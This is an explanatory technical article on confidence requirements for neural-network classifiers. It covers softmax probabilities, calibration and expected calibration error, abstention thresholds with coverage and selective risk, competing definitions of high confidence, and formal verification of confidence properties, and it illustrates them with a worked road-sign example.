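# Confidence requirements for classifiers: when a model must be sure and when it must abstain

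## What is a classifier's confidence, and why set requirements on it?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, or classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph of a road sign "stop", "yield" or "speed limit". Most classifiers also output a probability for every class, and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence in its answer. A confidence requirement is a rule about that number. One rule might let a car act on a sign reading only when confidence is at least 0.9, and another might cap confidence at 0.5 for photographs too blurred to read.

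People set confidence requirements to prevent two failures. The first is a classifier being confident when it is wrong. *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) repeats an account of a US Air Force target classifier that was right 25% of the time while reporting about 90% confidence. The second is a classifier being unsure when someone needs an answer. A sign reader that reports 0.4 confidence on every clear stop sign makes no confident mistakes, but a car cannot use its output to decide when to brake. Reducing either failure tends to increase the other, so useful requirements have to limit both.

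### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 2 for "stop", 1 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier answers "stop" with confidence 0.67.

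Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, checks that the outputs form a probability distribution, meaning that each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1. Both facts follow from the formula for any logits, and neither depends on how often "stop" is the right answer. For example, doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes or the label. A network whose logits were all twice as large would therefore make the same mistakes with more confidence.

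Training can push a network towards overconfidence. The usual training objective penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence. This need not make it more accurate on new images. During part of one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on test images rose. They did not claim to have found the cause of overconfidence, but the run shows that a network can get better at picking labels while its probabilities get worse.

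### Thresholds and abstention

Take an invented road-sign classifier and test it on 1,000 images. It reports only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Images | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 100 | 45 | 45% |

Overall it gets 840 images right, an accuracy of 84%. We can add a confidence threshold, the minimum confidence at which an output counts as sure. Below the threshold the classifier abstains, which means it returns no label and the case goes to a person, another system or a safe default. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that falls back on its other sensors and a diagnostic network that passes the patient to a doctor.

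Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, write them with a selection function $g$, which is 1 when the classifier answers and 0 when it abstains:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid g(X) = 1)$$

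On a test set both reduce to counting:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 160 | 100% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 105 | 90% | 11.7% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% |

A threshold of 0.7 sets the minimum confidence for each answer, and most answers are well above it. The average confidence among the 900 answers is 0.883, which is why the error rate is 11.7% rather than 30%.

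The lower error has a price. At a threshold of 0.9 the classifier withholds 400 answers, and 270 of them would have been right. Raise the threshold to 0.96 and it makes no mistakes at all, because it never answers. For this reason people who set a limit on selective risk normally watch coverage too. Davis mentions a practical version of the constraint: if human analysts examine every rejected case, a minimum coverage keeps them from being overloaded. (Where the costs of an error and of an abstention are known, they can fix the threshold directly.)

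Pugnana and colleagues trace the idea of a classifier that can abstain to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and the framework of coverage and risk to work by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought abstention to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* by putting a threshold on the largest softmax output. They noted that abstention requires only that answers more likely to be wrong get lower scores. If the road-sign classifier reported 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45, a threshold of 0.55 would select the same 600 images with the same 5% error.

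The quality of the ranking depends on the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax score with a score based on how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random parts switched off. When each method answered 60% of the images, the error rate on the answered images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

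*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: ambiguity, where a mistake is likely, and novelty, where the input differs greatly from the training data. For example, a sign half hidden by a branch is ambiguous, while one from a country missing from the training set is novel. A confidence threshold is meant for ambiguous inputs. It helps with novel ones only if they happen to get low confidence, which the softmax formula does not ensure.

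### Calibration

If ranking is enough for abstention, it may seem odd to care whether 0.95 really means 95%. But whoever writes "act above 0.9" into a specification, without first measuring errors at that threshold, is relying on the number's face value. Calibration is the property that justifies this. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

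About 80 of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The road-sign classifier meets this condition because the share of correct answers in each row of its table equals the confidence.

This definition covers only the largest probability. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 classification experiments, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from full calibration, which requires the whole set of probabilities to match the observed frequencies of the classes. The difference matters once a system uses the smaller probabilities. Davis describes a system that gives a vaguer answer instead of abstaining when its confidence is too low. If the requirement is 90%, it passes over "Toyota sedan" at 61% and "sedan" at 84% and answers "car" at 98%. The simplest way to get the figures for the broader classes is to add up the probabilities of all the sedans, then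 of all the cars, and these sums are trustworthy only if the smaller probabilities in them are accurate.

Most networks output a nearly continuous range of confidences, so few images share exactly the same value and nobody can count how many at 0.8132 were right. The standard remedy is to sort predictions into bins, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each one. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. To compress the plot into a single number, Guo and colleagues use the expected calibration error, or ECE. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them,

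$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m) \bigr|$$

The road-sign classifier has a gap of zero in every bin, so its ECE is also zero. If only 510 of the 600 images at 0.95 had been classified correctly, that bin would have an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 0.10. Since the bin holds 60% of the images, the ECE would be 0.06. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.10 in this example.

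Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and real networks have been both. Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that a still newer group was underconfident on familiar data. One of these models, ConvNeXt, classified more ImageNet test images correctly than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 versus 0.038.

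Where mistakes are dangerous, underconfidence is less harmful than overconfidence, but it still distorts a threshold, because a rule of "act above 0.9" then rejects answers that are right more than 90% of the time. Adjusting the outputs after training can correct much of this, but a uniform shift up or down is not always enough. The *CalArena* paper notes that a model can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

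### How far to trust a calibration score

A low ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of binning: the bin averages have sampling error, and opposite errors within one bin can cancel out.

The hidden errors are more worrying for anyone setting a threshold. Suppose the 600 most confident road-sign images consisted of 300 at confidence 0.91, of which 297 were right, and 300 at 0.99, of which 273 were right. The bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would still have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%, and ECE would still be zero. But the error rate would be 1% for the images at 0.91 and 9% for those at 0.99, so an engineer who raised the threshold to 0.98 for extra safety would keep only the less accurate group.

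Sampling error has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the number right among 100 images with confidence 0.45 varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 5. A test will therefore usually show a gap of a few points where none exists. Because the formula takes absolute values, these gaps can't cancel between bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased upwards for this reason.

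Choosing the number of bins involves a tradeoff, which Kipnis (2026) analyzes for forecasts of continuous quantities in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*. Wide bins let deviations cancel, while narrow ones hold too few samples to tell miscalibration from noise. The choice can noticeably change a reported score. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 stated its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, in its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the stated values clustered at a few points such as 90, 95 and 100, and shifting a bin's edge slightly moved many answers into a different bin.

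A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a known impossibility result for two-class models, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value $c$, then any estimator's worst-case bias over all possible data distributions is at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. At $c = 0.5$ this bound is 0.125, whereas a constant gap of ten percentage points gives a squared ECE of 0.01. The worst cases are distributions where accuracy fluctuates sharply with small changes in confidence, and they are probably rare in practice.

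Chatterjee and Barber's own measure doesn't use bins. It sorts the predictions by probability and multiplies each one's error by its neighbour's, so neighbouring errors in the same direction raise the score. On average, the score never exceeds the true squared error, and it comes close when accuracy varies smoothly.

Selective risk at a threshold fixed in advance has none of these problems. It is the proportion of the model's answers that are wrong, so 30 errors in 600 answers give 5%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Where labelled test data exist, this error rate is better evidence for a threshold than any calibration score.

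### Requirements on every input and requirements on averages

Calibration, coverage and selective risk are all averages over a population of inputs. A classifier can meet a requirement that selective risk stay at or below 5% and still make individual mistakes. A calibrated classifier that gives 600 answers at 0.95 confidence should be wrong on about 30 of them.

Other requirements apply to every input in a specified set, so a single exception violates them. One example is "No image in this set gets a wrong label with confidence of 0.9 or more." The road-sign classifier violates this requirement 30 times, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Testing can reveal a violation but can seldom prove that there are none, because the set usually contains far more images than anyone could try. Albarghouthi describes methods that run a network on an infinite set of inputs at once and show that the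 desired property holds for all of them.

Only some requirements can be proved for every input. Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats correctly, since nobody can define mathematically which images show a cat. Stop signs present the same problem. Provable requirements therefore tend not to depend on what an image truly shows. For instance, one might require that changing a few pixels leave the label unchanged, or that a robot never exceed a speed limit.

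Meeting a requirement that applies to every input does not guarantee good averages either. A road-sign classifier that kept its 84% accuracy but reported 0.4 confidence for every image would never be sure and wrong. But its confidence would be 44 points below its accuracy, and its coverage at a threshold of 0.9 would be zero.

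## How are "high confidence" and "low confidence" defined?

To check a requirement on every input, an engineer needs a predicate, a condition that is either true or false for each output. "The classifier is sure" becomes a predicate once someone picks a formula and a threshold, and several formulas are reasonable. A probability of 0.999 can count as sure under all of them, but the result can differ between formulas for 0.6 and, when there are many classes, even for 0.85.

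### Four formulas

Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest class probability and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. Four common high-confidence predicates are:

| Rule | The output counts as sure when |
|---|---|
| Confidence | $p_{(1)} \ge \tau$ |
| Named class | $p_c \ge \tau$, for a class $c$ chosen in advance |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \ge m$ |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \le h$ |

The confidence rule, which requires confidence to be at least the threshold, is the usual one for abstention, as in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a study of classifiers that fail while reporting high confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure but requires it to be strictly greater than the threshold. The difference rarely matters when outputs are nearly continuous, but it would for the road-sign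 classifier described earlier, which reports only 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.95, 600 images qualify under "at least" and none under "more than".

The named-class rule suits cases where only one label is dangerous to get wrong. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) study detectors of spam accounts and similar threats. They count an output as high confidence when the probability of "malicious" is at least a threshold such as 0.98. They set no such threshold for "benign" because the attack they want to prevent is a malicious item passing as harmless.

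The margin rule measures the top class's lead over the runner-up. Athavale and colleagues mention an earlier design that returns an extra class, written ⊥, whenever this lead is too small.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, it is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. With natural logarithms, that maximum is $\ln K$ for $K$ classes. (Conformal prediction, a different approach, returns a set of labels, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty.)

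### Where the formulas disagree

With two classes, the confidence, margin and entropy rules are equivalent and differ only in their thresholds. A confidence of 0.9 always corresponds to a margin of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.325, and as confidence rises, the margin rises and the entropy falls.

This link no longer holds with a third class. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives outputs A and B below as an example. Output C, which is not from the paper, separates entropy from the other two measures.

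| Output | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Suppose the confidence rule counts an output as sure at a confidence of at least 0.58, the margin rule at a margin of at least 0.3, and the entropy rule at an entropy of at most 0.8. The confidence rule selects A and C, the margin rule B and C, and the entropy rule only A. Entropy is lowest for A because A gives "speed limit" almost no probability. The close runner-up in A is a concern if a car must act on a single label, but A is the most useful of the three outputs if the car only needs to narrow down the possibilities.

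Higher thresholds reduce the disagreement between confidence and margin but don't remove it. If confidence is at least 0.9, the runner-up has at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.8. But a margin of 0.8 does not guarantee a confidence of 0.9, because with ten classes, one could have 0.82 and the other nine 0.02 each.

Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. At a confidence of 0.9, entropy is 0.325 if one other class has the remaining 0.1, and 0.545 if nine classes share it equally. A classifier with an entropy limit of 0.4 would therefore accept the first output and reject the second, although both have the same confidence. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives lower and upper bounds on entropy for a fixed top probability. These bounds differ by up to 1.10 with ten possible outcomes and up to 0.72 with five.

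*Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for using confidence to decide which answers to keep. It shows that if the largest probability for each input equals the chance that the answer is right, no other score separates right answers from wrong ones better. This condition is stronger than the calibration defined earlier, which only has to hold on average over all inputs with the same confidence. The paper also shows that the gap between the top two logits is an equally good score if the remaining classes have very little probability compared with the runner-up.

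Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and experiments have found no score that is always best. Kuboyama compared confidence, margin and entropy on image classifiers, using a measure that penalises errors more heavily when the model would have accepted them early. Each score was best at least once in the first four comparisons. To identify the best score exactly, Kuboyama's procedure had to read between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 labels across all ten comparisons. Someone choosing a score for a new classifier should therefore expect to test it, even if the predicted labels are the same under every score.

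### What the number of classes rules out

A classifier's confidence, its largest probability, can't be lower than $1/K$, because the $K$ probabilities add up to 1 and the largest can't be smaller than their average. With ten classes the minimum is 0.1, so a network can easily meet a cap of 0.5 on blurred photographs. With two classes the minimum is 0.5, so the network could meet the same cap only by giving both classes equal probability on every blurred photograph. With three classes the minimum is $1/3$, so no output could meet a cap of 0.3.

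A class with a probability above 1/2 is always the most probable, because all the others together have less than half. At exactly 1/2, two classes can tie. Below 1/2, a class can pass a threshold even though another class is more probable. In output A, for example, "yield" passes a named-class threshold of 0.35 although "stop" is the answer.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that gradient-based training can't directly use the condition "the true class has the highest score", because picking the highest score is not differentiable. Some methods instead require the probability of the true class to exceed a threshold $\eta$. Casadio and colleagues recommend setting $\eta$ above 0.5, since otherwise a network could meet the requirement and still give the wrong label. They cite earlier work that used 0.52.

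Setting a separate threshold for each class can cause a related mistake. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that chooses between YES, NO and TBD (too little evidence). Its formula returns the most probable option if any option reaches its own threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for YES and 0.3 for NO, and the probabilities are 0.60 for YES, 0.35 for NO and 0.05 for TBD. NO reaches its threshold, so the formula returns YES, the most probable option, even though YES is far below its own threshold. Keeping every threshold above 0.5 prevents this, because then only the most probable option can reach its threshold.

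### Why "not high" need not mean "low"

The simplest definition of low confidence is any confidence that isn't high. If high confidence starts at 0.9, then 0.89 is low. This works for a system with only two responses, such as answering or abstaining. But it weakens a requirement that confidence be low on unreadable inputs, because a network that reported 0.89 for every blurred photograph would meet it.

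A separate, lower threshold for low confidence fixes this. If confidence is high at 0.9 or more and low at 0.5 or less, the road-sign classifier's 600 images at 0.95 are high, its 100 at 0.45 are low, and its 300 at 0.75 are neither. "Must not be high" and "must be low" are now different requirements, and the 300 images in the middle satisfy only the first.

The definitions of high and low confidence should use the same measure. If high meant a confidence of at least 0.6 and low meant an entropy of at least 0.9, output C would count as both, and the system would have contradictory instructions for it.

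A system can also set two thresholds on the score for a single class and treat scores between them as low confidence. In *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), an inexpensive model scores how likely each database record is to satisfy a condition. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a second evaluator called the oracle. If the score is a probability, 0.03 for "yes" means 0.97 for "no", so a very low score indicates high confidence in "no".

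The definition of high confidence also has to account for a trained "don't know" class, such as TBD in the earlier example. The usual formula counts an output of 0.95 for TBD as high confidence, but the system should treat it as an abstention. The test for high confidence therefore has to exclude TBD and depend only on whether YES or NO reaches the threshold.

The confidence required can also depend on more than two conditions. *CATWAY* (2026) applies Yao's three-way decision model, whose options are accept, defer and reject, to a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The paper assigns a penalty to each mistake and uses the penalties to set the boundaries between the three responses. The robot estimates probabilities for four conditions of the instruction, including "clear" and "unsafe". It executes only if the probability of "clear" exceeds a weighted sum of the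 other three, in which "unsafe" has a weight of 18. If "unsafe" is the only alternative, the probability of "clear" must exceed 18/19, or about 0.947. A probability of 0.9 would not be enough, because $18 \times 0.1 = 1.8$, which is greater than 0.9. The required confidence therefore depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other conditions, which none of the four basic formulas takes into account.

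### From probabilities to logits

A condition on logits is often easier to work with than one on probabilities, because it avoids exponentials. The translation starts from the softmax formula. Let class 1 be the winner. Dividing the top and bottom of its probability by $e^{z_1}$ gives a form that Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, also use:

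$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)}}$$

Only differences between logits matter. With two classes there is a single difference, the gap $g = z_1 - z_2$, and the formula becomes $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Solving $p_1 \ge \tau$ for $g$ gives

$$g \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ the gap must be at least $\ln 9$, or 2.20.

With $K$ classes, let $g$ be the gap between the winner and the runner-up. The sum in the formula now has $K-1$ terms. The runner-up contributes $e^{-g}$ and no other class contributes more, so the sum lies between $e^{-g}$ and $(K-1)e^{-g}$. Confidence reaches $\tau$ exactly when the sum is at most $(1-\tau)/\tau$. This yields two conditions:

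$$\text{necessary: } g \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficient: } g \ge \ln\frac{(K-1)\,\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ and $K = 10$ the necessary gap is 2.20 and the sufficient gap is 4.39. Below 2.20, confidence is certainly under 0.9. From 4.39 upwards it is certainly at least 0.9. In between, the answer depends on the other eight classes:

| Gap to the runner-up | Confidence if all nine rivals tie | Confidence if eight rivals are negligible |
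|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 4.39 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The uncertain range is $\ln(K-1)$ wide for any threshold. With 1,000 classes and $\tau = 0.9$, it runs from 2.20 to 9.10, so the gap alone often doesn't determine whether confidence is high. Information about the remaining logits narrows the range. Wei and colleagues bound the probability by substituting bounds on each logit difference into the formula. For example, with ten classes, if the runner-up is 3 below the top logit and the other eight are at least 6 below it, confidence is at least 0.93, whereas a gap of 3 alone guarantees only 0.69.

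The choice of condition depends on whether high confidence is the "if" part of the requirement or the result the network must achieve. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses it as the "if" part, requiring a stable label only for inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. To include every such input, an engineer would use the necessary gap, 2.20, which also admits some inputs with confidence as low as 0.5. If the requirement is that the network *must* be confident, the safe choice is the sufficient gap, 4.39, which rejects some outputs that meet the original requirement, with confidence up to almost 0.99. Either substitution makes the requirement stricter, so proving the new version proves the original, but a violation of the new version may not violate the original.

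Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, derive both substitutions and the error each can introduce. They use the substitutions because most tools for proving properties of networks are built for linear conditions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoid the translation by defining confidence as the logit gap, which is the score of a class minus the best score of any other. A positive gap means the network predicts that class. This definition makes proofs easier, but a "confidence" of 3 can't be read as a chance of being right. With ten classes, it could correspond to any softmax confidence between 0.69 and 0.95.

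### Writing requirements in a formal language

Real requirements often combine several predicates. Afzal and colleagues, in a paper they revised in 2026, define a small grammar for such combinations. In the notation used above, with logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for $m$ classes, it has three levels:

$$
\begin{aligned}
LE &::= c_1 z_1 + \dots + c_m z_m + b \\
CC &::= \mathrm{Conf}(z, t) \bowtie b, \quad \text{where } \bowtie \text{ is } \le,\ \ge,\ < \text{ or } > \\
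PC &::= PC \wedge PC \;\mid\; PC \vee PC \;\mid\; CC \;\mid\; LE > 0 \;\mid\; LE \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

$LE$ is a linear expression, a weighted sum of logits plus a constant. $CC$ is a confidence constraint, which compares the softmax probability of class $t$, as a percentage, with a fixed number. $PC$ is the complete condition on the output, which combines these pieces with "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$). A separate condition describes the inputs, and the requirement holds if every input that meets it produces an output that meets $PC$.

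Take the three road-sign classes, with S for "stop", Y for "yield" and L for "speed limit". For photographs of a half-hidden stop sign, a designer might want the right label without high confidence:

$$(z_S - z_Y > 0) \wedge (z_S - z_L > 0) \wedge (\mathrm{Conf}(z,S) < 90)$$

For another set of stop signs, the designer might want the network either to be sure of "stop" or to have low confidence, and never to land in the middle zone:

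$$(\mathrm{Conf}(z,S) \ge 90) \vee \bigl(\mathrm{Conf}(z,S) \le 50 \wedge \mathrm{Conf}(z,Y) \le 50 \wedge \mathrm{Conf}(z,L) \le 50\bigr)$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give "stop" a confidence of 67%, satisfy the half-hidden-sign requirement and violate the other one.

The grammar works without a "not" operator because the opposite of "below 90" is "at least 90". "If P, then Q" becomes "the opposite of P, or Q". The confidence rule for a whole classifier joins constraints on individual named classes with "or", as in "S reaches 90, or Y does, or L does". A logit gap is a linear expression, but the margin between two probabilities and the entropy have no direct form in the grammar, because each confidence constraint compares a single class with a constant. Afzal and colleagues use the grammar to write several versions of robustness, including a relaxed one that tolerates low-confidence mistakes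 and a strong one that forbids large drops in confidence.

The grammar describes only outputs, so it cannot express "half-hidden" or "blurred". The designer has to specify those inputs some other way, usually as all images within a set distance of a given photograph. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, instead use a language called Con-spec, whose predicates concern concepts that people can recognise in an image. One of their requirements is that if an image contains the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears", the classifier must answer "truck" or "car". Another is that whenever the classifier answers "truck", "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears".

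Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to measure how strongly a concept is present in an image. They compare CLIP's internal representation of the image with its average representation of several captions that mention the concept. When the classifier is a separate model, they first learn a linear map from its internal representations to CLIP's. A Con-spec proof depends on these measurements, so it means less when CLIP recognises the concept poorly.

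Con-spec also has no confidence threshold. Its predicate for the classifier's answer is true whenever the class has the highest score, whether its probability is 0.34 or 0.99. Neither Con-spec nor Afzal and colleagues' grammar can express the requirement "if a photograph is blurred, confidence must be at most 0.5", because Con-spec has no confidence constraints and the grammar has no concept predicates.

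## Can a classifier be required to be decisive everywhere?

The simplest way to require decisiveness is to set a minimum confidence $\kappa$ for every input:

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) \ge \kappa$$

Athavale and colleagues give this formula as an example of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The bad event here is an unsure output, so a single one violates the requirement. For any $\kappa$ above 1/2, every standard network that predicts more than one class gives an unsure output for some input. Better training can't prevent this, because it follows from the network's continuity.

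### Why some inputs must be unsure

The proof makes three assumptions. First, the class probabilities change continuously with the input, as they do in standard networks with a softmax output. Second, the input domain is connected, as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is, meaning that it can't be split into separate open pieces. Third, the classifier predicts at least two classes across the domain.

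For each class $i$, let $U_i$ be the region where that class strictly wins:

$$U_i = \{x : p_i(x) > p_j(x) \text{ for every } j \ne i\}$$

Each $U_i$ is open, because if "stop" leads at some image, continuity keeps it in the lead for all images close enough to that one. The regions are also disjoint, because two classes can't both be strictly ahead. Suppose at least two of them contain some input. A connected domain is never a union of two or more disjoint, non-empty open sets, so some input $x^*$ lies in none of the regions, and the top classes tie there. (If fewer than two regions contain an input, a tie still exists, because the classifier can predict a second class only at a tie.) Two equal probabilities that add up to at most 1 are each at most 1/2, so the confidence at $x^*$ is at most 1/2 and the requirement fails.

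A photograph of a stop sign slowly fading into one of a yield sign illustrates the proof. The label has to change along the way, and where it changes, the two leading classes have equal scores.

The classifier must also be unsure near the tie. Confidence is at most 0.5 at $x^*$, so continuity keeps it below 0.9 in a neighbourhood of $x^*$. If confidence changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it stays below 0.9 within $0.4/L$ of the tie.

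In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this result for labels. A classifier that maps a box of inputs to a finite set of labels is continuous only if it gives the same label everywhere. They also allow the output to be a set of labels, and show that any robust approximation of a non-constant classifier must return more than one label for some input. In the tightest approximation, this happens only on the boundaries between classes, which typically have zero volume. A confidence threshold of 0.9 excludes more inputs, because the region where confidence falls below it has positive volume.

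The proof doesn't apply to digital images, because each pixel takes one of 256 values and so the set of images isn't connected. But one can still turn an image of a stop sign into one of a yield sign by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time. A classifier with confidence of at least 0.9 on every image in that chain must at some step go from at least 0.9 for one class to at least 0.9 for another, because of a change that nobody could see.

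A "don't know" class doesn't help either, if the classifier must be sure of that class whenever it chooses it. The classifier then has a boundary between "stop" and "don't know", and the same proof applies there. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) considers a driver at an unguarded railway crossing who must either cross ahead of the train or wait. People often propose a similar fix, that drivers should wait whenever they can't decide, but Lamport replies that a driver would then have to decide whether he can decide.

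### How large the unsure region is

Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single number $x$ as input and gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The gap between its two logits is $|x|$, so its confidence reaches 0.9 only where $|x|$ is at least 2.20, as calculated earlier. If the inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, confidence is below 0.9 on 4.39 of the 20 units, so coverage at a threshold of 0.9 is 78%. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, most lie close to zero and coverage is only about 3%.

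A steeper classifier has a smaller unsure region. Replacing $x$ with $10x$ in the formula shrinks the region to $|x| < 0.22$ and raises coverage on the evenly spread inputs to 98%. The region never disappears, though, and the labels don't change.

Deep networks behave the same way if one measures distance in feature space, the space of numbers the network computes just before the logits. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that confidence there is low only near a decision boundary, and gives a minimum confidence for any input at a known distance from the nearest boundary. With two classes, the logit gap equals the distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of $w_1 - w_2$, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If that length is 5, confidence reaches 0.9 at a distance of 0.44. These distances are hard to translate into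 differences between images, because two almost identical photographs can lie far apart in feature space.

### Requirements that leave room for doubt

A designer can keep the requirement of decisiveness and remove an ambiguous zone $Z$ from the domain $D$:

$$\forall x \in D \setminus Z:\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) \ge 0.9$$

In the one-dimensional example, removing all inputs between −2.5 and 2.5 is enough. In general, $Z$ has to separate the classes completely, because a classifier whose confidence stays above 1/2 on a connected piece of the remaining domain gives every input in that piece the same label. For a sign reader, removing blurred photographs is not enough, since a sharp image halfway between a stop sign and a yield sign would still connect the two classes. The designer must also define $Z$ without reference to the network, because every network would meet the requirement if $Z$ meant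 "wherever the network is unsure".

Suppose someone proves that confidence exceeds 1/2 for every image within a small distance of a photograph. Those images form a connected set, so by the same reasoning they all get the same label. The proof of decisiveness is therefore also a proof of local robustness, the requirement that the label stay the same within that distance.

This formulation requires a confident answer but doesn't require a correct one. A designer who wants both can state a condition on the input and require high confidence in a named class wherever it holds:

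$$\forall x:\ C_{\text{stop}}(x) \Rightarrow p_{\text{stop}}(x) \ge 0.9$$

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) defines a safety property of a network as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output.

The conditions for different classes need a gap between them. In the one-dimensional example, no continuous classifier can give "yes" a probability of at least 0.9 for every $x \ge 0$ and "no" a probability of at least 0.9 for every $x < 0$. If the conditions are $x \ge 1$ and $x \le -1$, a classifier that gives "yes" probability $1/(1+e^{-kx})$ meets both as long as $k$ is at least 2.20. A narrower gap requires the probability to change more steeply, so with $x \ge 0.1$ and $x \le -0.1$, $k$ must be at least 22.

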